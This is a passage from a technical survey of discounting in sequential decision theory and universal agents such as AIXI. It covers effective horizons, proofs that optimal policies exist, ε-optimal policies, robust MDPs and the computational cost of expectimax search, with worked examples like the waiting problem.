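Quadratic weights change the outcome in the example with arms A and B. At age t a trial of B is worth 1/20 + (19/40) · t/(t+1), which exceeds 1/2 once t is greater than 18. The best plan is to pull A until step 36 or 37 (the two are equally good) and then try B. In a ten-step experiment at age t, the agent loses at most a fraction 10/(t + 10) of the attainable value, which is 9 per cent at age 100 and 0.1 per cent at age 10,000. With a factor of 0.99, the bound is almost 10 per cent at every age. According to Hutter, in bandits and in MDPs where the agent can keep returning to every state, a Bayesian agent with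 weights 1/t² therefore eventually performs as well as one that knows the environment.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tests several discount functions on an agent that knows its environment. At each step the agent could collect a reward of 4 or move along a path that gave no reward until the sixth step, when it gave 1,000. Over 200 steps, agents with a geometric factor of 0.4 or less always took the small reward and collected 792 in total. Agents with a factor of 0.6 or more always followed the path and collected 33,000. The agent with weights t^−1.01 took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated, and finally kept to the path, collecting 15,412.

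Lamont and colleagues attribute the switch to the growing horizon, but the discount weights alone cannot explain the first hundred steps. At age 1, these weights make the reward of 1,000 five steps later worth about 164 and six rewards of 4 worth less than 10 in total, so an exact planner would follow the path from the start. The delay more likely arose because the agent planned by random simulation and looked only seven steps ahead. A growing horizon can still cause such a switch. If the path gave 30 instead of 1,000, its reward would be worth 4.9 at age 1, against 9.7 for the six rewards of 4, but 0.27 against 0.22 at age 100.

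A lengthening horizon also makes some environments harder to learn. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, look for a policy whose gap to the optimal value, averaged over time, shrinks to zero in every deterministic computable environment. Such a policy exists for geometric weights (though no algorithm computes it) but not for the weights 1/(t(t+1)).

The proof for the quadratic weights uses an environment in which "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays slightly less. A policy that repeatedly went down from some step t to step 2t would lose a fixed amount over a fixed share of its life, so a successful policy must eventually stop doing so. The environment can then be changed so that such a long run of "down" makes every later "down" pay 1. The policy never discovers this, and its value stays near 1/2 when almost 3/4 was attainable. With geometric weights, the experiments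 that matter have a bounded length, so the agent can run them less and less often. But it also has an easier standard to meet, because rewards beyond its fixed horizon barely affect the optimal value it is compared with.

### Letting the environment carry the time preference

Legg and Hutter considered weighting the reward at time t by 1/t² in their measure of intelligence, partly because this makes the agent look ahead in proportion to its age. They then dropped the weights and instead required each environment's total reward to be at most 1, so any preference about timing comes from how the environment assigns rewards.

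Any discounted problem with rewards between 0 and 1 can be put in this form by multiplying the reward of step t by γ_t/Γ_1, which keeps the total from exceeding 1. The plain total in the new environment ranks policies exactly as the discounted total did in the old one. Hutter's universal weights, which he favoured in 2003, use a similar idea. They give step t the weight 2^−K(t), where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that prints t. No algorithm can compute these weights exactly, but up to a constant factor they are at least as large as any computable weights with a finite sum, so an environment can reproduce those time preferences by giving smaller rewards.

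The converse fails because environments with bounded total reward, such as the waiting problem, need not favour early rewards. Lattimore and Hutter call the approach elegant because it allows much more complex preferences than a list of weights. However, they note that weights give whoever controls the agent a direct way to adjust how short-sighted it is.

The approach has lasted in theoretical work on measuring intelligence. For example, *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) leaves any discounting to the environments. But the approach proved impractical for an actual test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) used random programs as environments and could not tell whether a program would respect the bound on total reward. They considered geometric weights, which would let them end a trial once little weight was left,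 but these weights count the later steps least, when the agent has learned the most. They settled on undiscounted rewards between −100 and 100 over trials of a set length, which amounts to giving the agent a fixed lifetime.

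## Proving that an optimal policy exists

In the waiting problem, every summable list of weights tried so far had a best stopping step, but equal weights have none. Lattimore and Hutter prove that summable weights guarantee an optimal policy if the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the history and the latest action together determine the reward. The environment may depend on its past in any way.

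Assuming determined rewards loses little generality. If a reward is random with finitely many possible values, the designer can include the drawn value in the observation and use the expected value as the reward. The agent then has the same information, and every policy keeps its value.

The theorem also covers weights without a finite sum, including equal weights, if the environment pays little enough late in the agent's life. Write h_{<t} for the history before step t. Lattimore and Hutter's condition, their Assumption 9, is

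lim_{t→∞} sup_π E[ V^π(h_{<t}) ] = 0,

where the expectation is over the histories that π itself produces. The expected value still to come after step t must go to 0, even for the policy that has the most left. Summable weights satisfy this in every environment because the value still to come never exceeds Γ_t.

An environment can also satisfy the condition with every weight equal to 1. Suppose that after each step, all later rewards become 0 with probability 1/10. Whatever the agent does, its expected total reward from step t onwards is at most 10 · 0.9^(t−1), which is less than 0.06 at step 50.

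The supremum in the condition matters. In the waiting problem with equal weights, each policy has less and less reward left as time passes, and a policy that stops at step 20 has none left after that. But for every t, some policy waits until long after t and has almost 1 left, so the supremum is 1 at every t.

For non-negative rewards, the same condition appears in Schäl (1975), in *Conditions for Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, almost forty years earlier.

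### The proof

The proof treats policies as points in a space and shows that the value is a continuous function on that space. If the space is compact, a continuous function on it has a maximum.

Lattimore and Hutter define the distance between two deterministic policies as e^(−T), where T is the earliest step at which they choose different actions after some history. If they never differ, the distance is 0. In the waiting problem, "stop at step 3" and "stop at step 5" are e^(−3), or about 0.05, apart. "Stop at step 100" and "never stop" are e^(−100) apart, which is almost 0.

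A space like this one is compact if every infinite sequence of its points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. This holds when the sets of actions and percepts are finite, because there are then only finitely many ways to act during the first t steps. With two actions and two percepts, the agent can face 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 different histories in its first three steps, so it has 2^21, or about two million, ways to act.

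Every infinite sequence of policies has a convergent subsequence. Infinitely many of the policies must act alike at step 1. Among those, infinitely many also act alike at step 2 after every history, and so on for each later step. To build the subsequence, we pick one policy from the group for step 1, then one that comes later in the sequence from the group for step 2, and so on. The chosen policies agree for more and more steps, so they converge to the policy that acts at each step t as the policies in the group for step t do.

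To show that the value is continuous, suppose two policies agree from step t through step m − 1. After a history that ends just before step t, every continuation through step m − 1 has the same probability under both policies, so they earn the same expected reward before step m. From step m onwards, each earns between 0 and Γ_m. Their values therefore differ by at most Γ_m, or by Γ_m/Γ_t if the values are normalised.

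By this truncation bound, the effective horizon is also the number of steps for which two policies must agree to guarantee that their values are close. For weights without a finite sum, the supremum in Assumption 9 replaces Γ_m.

The optimal value is a supremum, so some sequence of policies has values that approach it. A subsequence converges to a policy π. Since the value is continuous, the value of π is the limit of the values along the subsequence, which is the optimal value.

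In the waiting problem, the policies "stop at step n" converge to "never stop" as n grows. With weights 0.9^t, their values are 0.9^n · n/(n+1), which tend to 0, the value of never stopping. With equal weights, their values rise towards 1, but the limiting policy still earns 0. The space of policies is compact under both weightings, but with equal weights the value is not continuous.

### One policy for every history

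Lattimore and Hutter's proof maximises the value at the start, so the resulting policy is guaranteed to act optimally only after histories it can reach.

Stachurski, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, give conditions under which a policy that is optimal from one state is optimal from every state. The conditions concern which states the process can reach from which others. They help little when the states are complete histories, because an agent that has waited can never reach a history in which it stopped instead.

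One can instead build a policy that is optimal everywhere by choosing a best action at each history. Let V*(h) be the optimal value after a history h that ends just before step t. It satisfies

V*(h) = max_a E[ γ_t r_t + V*(h a e_t) ],

where h a e_t is the history extended by action a and percept e_t. The left side cannot be larger, because after its next action no policy gets more than the optimal value of the new history. It cannot be smaller either. For each possible new history, some policy comes within ε of the optimal value, and the agent can decide which of these policies to follow once it has seen the percept.

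Let π* choose an action that attains the maximum after every history, breaking ties by a fixed order. Applying the equation repeatedly up to step m gives

V*(h) = E[ γ_t r_t + … + γ_{m−1} r_{m−1} ] + E[ V*(h_{<m}) ],

with both expectations under π*. The last term is at most Γ_m, so it vanishes as m grows, and the remaining sum tends to the value of π*. Hence π* attains the optimal value after h, and since h was arbitrary, after every history.

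The last step fails in the waiting problem with equal weights, where always waiting attains the maximum at every step but the optimal value still to come stays at 1. Schäl describes the two requirements for an optimal policy in terms that Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage introduced in their theory of gambling. The policy must be thrifty, meaning that it chooses actions that attain the maximum, and equalizing, meaning that it eventually leaves little to be gained. Always waiting is the only thrifty policy in this problem, and it is not equalizing. Summable weights make every policy equalizing, so choosing a best action at each step is enough.

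When the weights are not summable, Assumption 9 makes the last term vanish after every history that some policy reaches with positive probability, but it does not constrain the environment after histories that no policy can reach. This does not matter if one ranks policies only on histories that can occur, as *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) does.

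The policy π* is deterministic, and randomising could not improve on it, because the value of a random choice between actions is a weighted average of their values, which cannot exceed the largest.

This construction proves the existence theorem without using compactness. The compactness proof is still useful for objectives that do not split into an immediate reward and a future value.

### Other utilities of the whole history

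Wyeth and Hutter replace the discounted sum with a utility that depends on the entire history, and show that an optimal policy exists whenever this utility is continuous. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of a history almost determines its utility. More exactly, for any history, the gap between the highest and lowest utilities among histories that share its first n steps shrinks to 0 as n grows.

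The largest weighted reward γ_t r_t in a history is a continuous utility if the weights tend to 0. It isn't a sum of separate contributions, because once the agent has received a large weighted reward, a smaller one doesn't change the utility.

When the sets of actions and percepts are finite, the space of infinite histories is also compact, so every continuous utility function on it is uniformly continuous. For each ε, there is therefore an n such that any two histories that agree for the first n steps differ in utility by at most ε. Two policies that agree for n steps then differ in value by at most ε, and the rest of the compactness proof is unchanged. Every continuous utility thus has a kind of effective horizon, even if its definition contains no discount weights.

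Wyeth and Hutter also assign utilities to histories that end, and require the utility function to be continuous there too. Their result therefore applies to AIXI, whose model of the world assigns some probability to no further percept arriving.

An optimal policy still exists if the objective is only upper semicontinuous, which is a weaker condition than continuity. Upper semicontinuity means that when a sequence of policies converges, the value of the limiting policy is at least the limit of their values, so the value can jump up in the limit but not down. In the proof, the values along the subsequence approach the optimal value, so the limiting policy has at least that value. No policy can have more, so the limiting policy is optimal.

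For example, suppose every reward is zero or negative and every weight is 1. The total up to step m then never increases with m, so the value of a policy is the infimum of its expected totals over m. Each expected total is continuous in the policy, and an infimum of continuous functions is upper semicontinuous. An optimal policy therefore exists without any discounting, although its value may be −∞. This is why the waiting problem gains an optimal policy when 1 is subtracted from every reward and stopping ends the interaction.

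Assumption 9 is stated for non-negative rewards. Schäl's version also allows negative rewards, and it restricts only the gains that a policy can still make at late times. Late losses can be arbitrarily large, since they give an agent no reason to put off a decision.

The same asymmetry holds between avoiding an event and bringing it about. If the utility is 1 when an event never happens and 0 when it does, the utility is upper semicontinuous, so some policy has the best possible chance of avoiding the event forever. If the utility is instead 1 when the event happens at some time and 0 otherwise, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose the event is a success, and stopping at step t succeeds with probability t/(t+1). As in the waiting problem, stopping one step later always gives a higher chance of success, so no policy has the highest chance.

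### Infinitely many actions

A robot that sets the angle of a joint chooses from a continuum of actions. Research on dynamic programming in the 1970s found conditions under which an optimal policy exists even when such sets are infinite. Lattimore and Hutter remark that without finite sets of actions and observations they would have to settle for ε-optimal policies, and *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* leaves infinite sets to future work.

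Lattimore and Hutter's distance is no longer suitable, because two policies that start by choosing 0.5 and 0.5001 are as far apart as any two policies can be. Schäl works with actions instead of whole policies. He assumes that rewards have an upper bound and uses the following conditions.

- The set of available actions in each state is compact, and a limit of available actions is available in the limiting state.
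- The reward is upper semicontinuous in the state and the action.
- The distribution of the next state varies continuously with the current state and action, in the sense that the expectation of every bounded continuous function of the next state does.
- The gains still to be made after step t tend to 0 as t grows.

He proves that there is then an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. He also proves that if the actions that are best with n steps left converge as n grows, their limit is best for the endless problem. With weights 0.9^t, the best policy in the waiting problem is to stop at step 3 for every lifetime of at least three steps, so this is also best for the endless problem. With equal weights, the last of his conditions fails, and the limit of the best policies is to wait forever.

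Schäl formulates his results in terms of states, but notes that they extend to models in which everything depends on the past. Because the past includes earlier actions, the continuity condition then requires the percept probabilities to vary continuously with every action taken so far, not just the latest one. Suppose the agent first chooses a number a between 0 and 1. The next percept is the same whatever a is, and the reward at step 2 is a if a is less than 1 and 0 if a equals 1. No first action is best, even though the percept probabilities at step 1 vary continuously with a.

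When there are uncountably many histories, a rule that picks a best action after each one could be so irregular that its expected reward is undefined. Under certain conditions, a selection theorem guarantees that a sufficiently regular rule for picking best actions exists. Schäl's 1972 article, *On Continuous Dynamic Programming*, used such a theorem for rewards that depend on the whole history. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives compact action sets with continuous transitions and rewards as an example of sufficient conditions.

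Compactness can fail in ordinary problems. A shopkeeper deciding how much stock to hold can choose any level from the current one upwards, so the set of actions is unbounded. Schäl shows that it suffices to find a compact set of actions such that, for every finite number of remaining steps, no action outside the set is better than the best one inside it. For example, storage costs may rule out very large orders.

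Kertz and Nachman (1979), in *Persistently Optimal Plans for Nonstationary Dynamic Programming*, allow infinite action sets and a general utility that depends on the whole history. The utility is never positive and need not be a sum over time. Under continuity assumptions similar to Schäl's, and further conditions on the conditional expectations of the utility, they prove that some deterministic policy remains optimal as the process unfolds. They also show that such a policy must be thrifty and equalizing.

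Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies how much of the history an agent has to remember when its tastes depend on past consumption, as with a habit, over a fixed number of periods. Two histories can share one state if they end in the same physical situation and the agent is indifferent between them under every future plan, now and after any further step. With compact consumption sets and continuous preferences, choosing a best action in each of these states gives a policy that is optimal among all policies that use the full history.

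These results do not settle the case of AIXI with a continuum of actions. If a program reads the digits of an action one by one and approximates a probability from below, that probability can drop suddenly at a single action. For example, an environment could read the binary digits of a number a until it finds a 0, then give a reward of 1 with probability a. If a is 1, written 0.111…, the search never ends and no percept arrives. The expected reward is therefore almost 1 for values of a just below 1 but zero at a = 1, so there is no best action. AIXI's mixture would include environments like this one, so a proof would have to show that the mixture still has a best action.

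### When the environment is uncertain

The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, November 2026) use the compactness argument for an agent that does not know the transition probabilities of an MDP. The agent has a set of candidate probabilities, and a policy's score is its lowest expected discounted reward over them.

For each candidate, ignoring all rewards after the first H steps changes the value by at most r·γ^H/(1−γ), where r is the largest absolute reward. The truncated value depends on only finitely many of the policy's choices and is a polynomial in their probabilities. The full value is therefore continuous in the policy, so the lowest value over the candidates is upper semicontinuous.

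Policies here may randomise, so each one assigns a probability distribution over actions to every finite history. The set of such distributions is compact for a single history, and by Tychonoff's theorem the set of all policies is compact too. So an optimal policy exists, whatever the set of candidates.

The optimal policy may have to remember the past, even though every candidate environment is an MDP. In Grand-Clément's example, one of two actions leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. After either state, it returns to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy that ignores the past chooses at random each time and has a worst-case value of 2.37. A policy that chooses at random once and then always takes the action it has learned is good has a value of 4.29.

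The optimal policy may also have to randomise, and it may stop being optimal after some later history. Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows both. A fair coin puts the agent in situation A or situation B, and a single unknown number p between 0 and 1 affects both. In A, the best action earns 1 − p on average. In B, the agent can earn 0 for certain or take a gamble that earns 2p − 1 on average. There are no later rewards.

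Before the coin toss, the best plan is to take the gamble in B with probability 1/2. The expected reward is then

1/2 · (1 − p) + 1/2 · 1/2 · (2p − 1) = 1/4

for every p. If the agent always takes the certain 0 in B, the worst case is p = 1, and it expects nothing. If it always gambles, the worst case is p = 0, and it again expects nothing. But once the coin has put the agent in B, gambling with probability 1/2 has a worst case of −1/2, and the certain 0 is better. No policy is best both before the toss and after it.

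The construction with best actions fails because the worst p differs between A and B, so a plan's score is no longer the average of its scores in the two situations. Similarly, randomising helps because a randomised policy's expected value under each candidate p is an average over the policies it mixes, and the lowest of these averages can exceed the average of those policies' lowest values.

An objective that takes the highest of several expected values behaves differently. One example is the mean-variance objective, which is the mean of the total reward R minus a multiple λ of its variance. The variance is the smallest value of E[(R − y)²] over all numbers y, so the objective equals the largest value of E[R − λ(R − y)²] over y. For each y this is an ordinary expected utility, which some deterministic policy maximises, so the policy that does so for the best y maximises the whole objective.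 *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* proves that such a policy exists, but its actions have to depend on the rewards received so far.

Grand-Clément recovers policies that are optimal from every starting point by assuming that the set of candidates is rectangular, meaning that the unknown probabilities in one state do not restrict those in another. In the coin example, A and B would then each have their own unknown p, and the agent would take the certain 0 in B both before and after the toss.

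## How existence fails and what to use instead

An optimal policy may not exist even when every policy has a finite value. In that case, one of two steps in the compactness proof fails. In the waiting problem with equal weights, continuity fails because the value drops to 0 at the limiting policy, which waits forever. In other problems, compactness fails because the successively better policies do not converge to any policy.

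### Better policies that act later and later

Weights that shrink to 0 do not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. For example, weights of 1/t shrink to 0, but their sum is infinite. The waiting problem happens to have an optimal policy under these weights. Stopping at step t is worth 1/t · t/(t+1) = 1/(t+1), which is largest at t = 1, so the agent should stop at once.

A different pay rule brings the trouble back. Suppose that an agent that waits for t steps and then stops receives a reward of 1 at each of the next t steps, and nothing afterwards. In this deferred-pay problem, waiting for t steps is worth

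1/(t+1) + 1/(t+2) + … + 1/(2t),

which is 0.5 for t = 1, 0.583 for t = 2 and 0.669 for t = 10. Waiting one step longer always adds 1/((2t+1)(2t+2)). The values approach ln 2, about 0.693, and never reach it, so no policy is best even though every reward is 0 or 1. The proof breaks at the continuity step. However late the agent starts to collect, it can still collect about 0.69, so rewards after step m never become negligible.

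Hyperbolic weights, which economists use to describe human impatience, shrink at this same rate. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising them to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite and barely changes the weights at short delays.

Even with summable weights, an optimal policy may not exist if the rewards have no upper bound. Suppose that stopping at step t gives a reward of t/(t+1) divided by the weight γ_t. After discounting, this is the waiting problem with equal weights again, so every policy is worth less than 1 and none is best. The rewards need not grow quickly. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for stopping eventually grows by about 1 per cent per step.

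### No best action at a single step

Suppose the agent can choose among infinitely many arms, and arm n always pays 1 − 1/n. Every reward is below 1, and always pulling arm n has a normalised value of 1 − 1/n whatever the discount weights. The optimal value is therefore 1, but no policy attains it. No choice of discounting fixes this, because there is no best arm even for a single pull.

The compactness step fails here. Any two of the policies "always pull arm n" differ at step 1, so they are e^(−1), or about 0.37, apart in Lattimore and Hutter's distance, and no subsequence converges. Adding an arm with reward 1 and treating it as the limit of the others makes the set of arms compact and gives it a best arm. If the added arm has reward 0 instead, the set is still compact, but the reward drops at the limit, so there is again no best arm.

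One can also write the waiting problem as a single choice from such a list, in which option n is "stop at step n" and pays 1 − 1/(n+1). This list is not compact if it leaves out the option of never stopping. Adding that option makes the list compact but the value discontinuous, so which assumption fails depends on how one writes the problem down.

With finitely many actions, bounded rewards and summable weights, an optimal policy exists even if the set of percepts is countably infinite. Lattimore and Hutter's policy space is then no longer compact, because policies can differ at step 2 in their response to any one of infinitely many percepts. But one can still construct an optimal policy by choosing a best action after each history, which only requires comparing the finitely many actions.

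### Optimal policies outside the conditions

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. Let the utility of a history be 1 if the agent ever presses a certain button and 0 otherwise. This utility is discontinuous, because histories in which the agent first presses at step n all have utility 1, but as n grows they converge to the history in which it never presses, which has utility 0. The problem also violates Lattimore and Hutter's condition on late rewards, since for every t there is a policy that has not pressed by step t and can still gain the full utility of 1. Yet pressing at once is optimal, and if the agent hasn't pressed yet, pressing now is still optimal.

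With the same kind of utility, the agent had no optimal policy when it could try only once and its chance of success grew the longer it waited. A continuous utility guarantees an optimal policy in every environment, but with a discontinuous one, whether an optimal policy exists depends on the environment.

In both examples, the agent must reach a target at some time. In *Stochastic Reachability Games on Countably Infinite Graphs*, Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues note that the histories that succeed at such a task form an open set. Each successful history has a finite beginning that guarantees success, whatever follows. The utility can therefore fall in the limit but cannot rise, and a fall can prevent an optimal policy from existing.

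Some events, such as pressing the button infinitely often, can't be decided from any finite history. Wyeth and Hutter remark that optimal policies for such tail events are commonly undefined, but such policies sometimes exist. For example, the utility of pressing infinitely often is discontinuous at every history, yet pressing at every step is optimal.

A finite set of states can also guarantee that an optimal policy exists, without assuming continuity. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2020) explain in *How to Play in Infinite MDPs* that if an MDP has finitely many states, a single policy that depends only on the current state maximises the probability of reaching a target from every state. Their counterexample for infinitely many states is in effect the waiting problem, where the agent's chance of reaching the target rises towards 1 the longer it delays its attempt.

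Suppose that the agent can reach the target from every state with positive probability. If there are finitely many states, the smallest of these probabilities is also positive, so an agent that keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability 1. With infinitely many states, the probabilities can shrink toward zero as the agent moves away from the target. For example, a walk on the numbers 0, 1, 2, … that goes up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4 reaches 0 from state n with probability (2/3)^n, which is positive but below 1 for every n above 0. An environment that depends on its whole past has infinitely many states in general, so the guarantee does not extend to it unless a finite summary of the history is enough.

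### Settling for ε

The usual fix is to accept an ε-optimal policy. If the optimal value after a history is finite, then by the definition of a supremum some policy comes within ε of it after that history. For ε = 0.01, the agent in the waiting problem with equal weights can stop at step 99, or at its first opportunity after that. The agent with infinitely many arms can always pull arm 100.

The harder requirement is that one policy be within ε of the optimal value after every history. This is easy to meet when the weights are positive and have a finite sum. After each history that ends just before step t, the agent picks an action whose optimal value is at most εγ_t below the best. The losses from step t onwards then add up to at most εΓ_t, which is ε after normalisation. So with summable weights and bounded rewards, having infinitely many actions to choose from lowers the agent's value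 by at most ε. Without a finite sum, this method can fail completely. For example, it allows the agent to wait forever in the waiting problem with equal weights.

A policy that is ε-optimal only at the start can still act badly from some later step onward. Suppose working gives a reward of 1 at each step, idling gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that works for 459 steps and then idles forever loses less than 0.01 in normalised value as seen from step 1. Once it begins to idle, which it is certain to do, its normalised value is 0 when it could be 1. A designer who tests the agent only by its discounted score from the start would miss this failure. Leike rules it out by requiring ε-optimality after every history.

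Near-optimality at the start constrains later behaviour more when there is no discounting. Suppose again that the aim is to reach a target, and that a policy's success probability at the start is within ε² of the optimal value. The probability that it ever reaches a state where it is more than ε short of optimal is at most ε, because otherwise switching to a better policy on reaching such a state would gain more than ε² overall. With ε = 0.1, a policy within 0.01 at the start has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever being more than 0.1 short. This argument does not rule out the idling agent, because discounting gives its later losses very little weight at the start.

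Donald Ornstein used this bound in 1969 to prove that, for every ε > 0, a single policy that looks only at the current state is within ε of the best success probability from every state. The proof, which Kiefer and colleagues retell, handles the states one at a time. For each state, it finds a policy that does very well from there and fixes that policy's choices, but only in states where the policy is nearly optimal. The tolerance halves in every round, so the losses add up to less than ε. If there are countably many complete histories, they can serve as the states, so an agent that only wants to reach a target has a policy that is ε-optimal after every history, with no discounting and no restriction on how the environment uses the past.

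### Where ε-optimality fails

Lattimore and Hutter warn that without their condition on late rewards, even ε-optimal policies need not exist. The deferred-pay problem with equal weights is an example. Waiting for t steps earns a total of t, so every deterministic policy has a finite value, but these values have no upper bound. The supremum is therefore infinite, and no deterministic policy has a value within ε of it.

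Lattimore and Hutter consider only deterministic policies, but a randomised policy can be optimal if infinite values are allowed. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin after 2, 4, 8, … steps of waiting and stops at the first heads. It stops after 2^n steps with probability 2^−n and then collects 2^n, so each n adds 1 to the expected total, which is infinite. This policy's value equals the supremum, so it counts as optimal, even though it collects just 2 half the time. The policy that ignores the first million tosses also counts as optimal.

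Even where ε-optimal policies exist, the criterion may accept policies the designer doesn't want. In the waiting problem with equal weights, stopping at step 99 is within 0.01 of the supremum, but so is stopping at step one billion. A designer who cares about delay needs a separate requirement, such as stopping at the earliest step that meets the tolerance. The tolerance is also in units of reward, so multiplying all rewards by 100 turns a shortfall of 0.01 into a shortfall of 1.

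Limiting a policy's memory can do more harm. *A Note on Positive Dynamic Programming* reports that in MDPs with countably many states and non-negative total rewards, policies that look only at the current state can do nearly as well as possible from any given start. This isn't true of every objective. T. P. Hill asked in 1979 whether an agent that aims to visit certain states infinitely often can always do nearly as well as possible by looking only at the current state and the step number. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample and proves that adding one bit of memory to these is enough.

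For some other objectives, no finite amount of memory is enough. *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives* (2022) studies an agent whose goal is a running total of rewards with a lower limit of at least 0. The paper constructs an MDP in which a policy that uses the whole history succeeds with probability 1, but every finite-memory policy succeeds with probability 0, even though the state reveals the step number. So no finite-memory policy is ε-optimal for any ε below 1.

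### Finding the fault and choosing a repair

One can find which assumption fails by examining how the actions change along a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum.

| What happens as the policies improve | What is broken | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Their values grow without limit | The optimal value is infinite | A discount or a fixed lifetime, but not ε |
| The values are bounded, but the decisive action comes later and later | Late rewards do not become negligible: the weights have an infinite sum, or the rewards outgrow them | A stronger discount, a fixed lifetime, or ε |
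| The action at some fixed step never settles down | The set of actions is not compact | Adding the missing limit action, cutting the list short, or ε |
| The action settles down, but the limit action pays less than its neighbours | The reward is not upper semicontinuous in the action | Correcting the reward at the limit, or ε |

Discounting does not help in the last two cases, because the agent would have no best action even if the problem lasted only one step. When the policies act later and later, several repairs work, and the waiting problem illustrates the drawbacks of each.

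| Repair | What the agent does in the waiting problem | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.99 | Stops at step 9 or 10 for a reward of about 0.9 | The designer must choose a time scale, and the agent turns down slow projects |
| Fixed lifetime of 1,000 steps | Stops at step 1,000 for a reward of 0.999 | An agent switched off at step 999 earns nothing |
| Only environments whose late rewards vanish, or with finitely many states | The problem is excluded | No guarantee if the agent meets an excluded environment |
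| Only policies that stop by step 1,000 | Stops at step 1,000 for a reward of 0.999 | The limit has to suit the problem, and a badly chosen restriction can lose everything |
| ε = 0.01 | Stops at any step from 99 onwards | No bound on the delay |

The choice of discount or lifetime matters more in the deferred-pay problem, where the agent decides how much to earn as well as when. The agent does best by waiting 69 steps if the discount factor is 0.99, and 500 steps if its lifetime is 1,000 steps. The first plan collects 69 in total and the second 500, and under the original objective there is no reason to prefer 500 to any larger total.

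## Computing an optimal or nearly optimal policy

Even when an optimal policy exists, the agent still has to work out which actions are optimal. The policy in the existence proof takes an action with the highest optimal value after every history, but these values depend on an endless future. Searching a finite number of steps ahead gives the values approximately, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps. Finding an exactly optimal action can be impossible, even for a program with unlimited time and complete knowledge of the environment.

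### Searching forward from a history

In normalised form, the Bellman equation for the optimal value is

V*(h) = max_a Σ_e ν(e | h, a) · (γ_t r + Γ_{t+1} V*(h a e)) / Γ_t,

where ν(e | h, a) is the probability of percept e after history h and action a, and r is the reward in e. With geometric weights, the last factor is (1 − γ) r + γ V*(h a e). Replacing V* on the right with the equation itself, again and again, gives the expectimax recursion, which maximises over actions and averages over percepts in turn:

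max_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … (γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + …) · ν(e_t e_{t+1} … | h, a_t a_{t+1} …) / Γ_t.

Suppose an agent acts for two steps and weights their rewards equally. At each step it goes left or right and receives a reward of 0 or 1. At step 1, left gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.5. The probabilities at step 2 depend on the action and reward at step 1.

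| Step 1 | Left pays with probability | Right pays with probability | Best action at step 2 | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, reward 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Left | 0.5 |
| Left, reward 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Right | 0.4 |
| Right, reward 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Left | 0.9 |
| Right, reward 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Right | 0.7 |

The search starts at the end, where it picks the better action in each row, and then averages over the rewards of step 1:

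- left: 0.6 · (1 + 0.5)/2 + 0.4 · (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.53
- right: 0.5 · (1 + 0.9)/2 + 0.5 · (0 + 0.7)/2 = 0.65

The agent should go right, although going left gives a larger immediate reward. Left would be better if the second step had less than about 0.29 times the weight of the first.

Hutter stresses that the order of the operations matters. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could achieve a value of at most 0.55, by choosing right and then left. Choosing the second action after seeing the first reward raises the value by 0.10.

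Expectimax also takes much less computation than comparing policies one by one. With two actions and two percepts, there are about two million deterministic policies for three steps, but the search tree has only 4³ = 64 leaves.

### Cutting the search off

The truncation bound implies that a search to the end of the effective horizon finds the optimal value to within ε. The agent can then search again at every step, each time up to a new cut-off. Its plan may change, but with summable weights and non-negative rewards, it does not lose another ε with each change.

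Write W_t(h) for the highest expected weighted reward from step t up to the cut-off in use at step t. The agent's action attains this maximum, so W_t(h) is the expected value of γ_t r_t plus the best reward from step t + 1 up to the same cut-off. At step t + 1 the cut-off is at least as late, and later rewards cannot lower the total, so

W_t(h) ≤ E[ γ_t r_t + W_{t+1} ].

Applying this repeatedly bounds W_t(h) by the rewards the agent collects plus a remainder of at most Γ_m, which tends to 0 as m grows. The agent therefore earns at least the value its first search computed, and its value is within ε of the optimum after every history. With equal weights the remainder does not tend to 0, which is why the agent that always counted two steps in the waiting problem never stopped.

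The bound covers the worst case. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it requires a search of 22 steps, but two steps are enough in the waiting problem. The agent compares stopping now with stopping at the next step, and stops at step 3, which is optimal.

### What the search costs

With two actions and two percepts, each further step multiplies the number of leaves by four.

| Discount factor | ε | Depth | Leaves |
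|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 22 | about 10^13 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 44 | about 10^26 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 230 | about 10^138 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 459 | about 10^276 |

At a billion leaves per second, the search in the first row takes almost five hours per decision. The problem is worse when the horizon grows with the agent's age. With the quadratic weights 1/(t(t+1)) and ε = 0.1, an agent of age t has to look 9t steps ahead. At age 100 its tree has about 10^542 leaves, and each further step of age multiplies that number by 4^9, or about 262,000. Hutter considers an agent whose percepts are as rich as camera images and gives 2^65536 as a typical number of combinations of action and percept, which is too many to search exhaustively even one step ahead.

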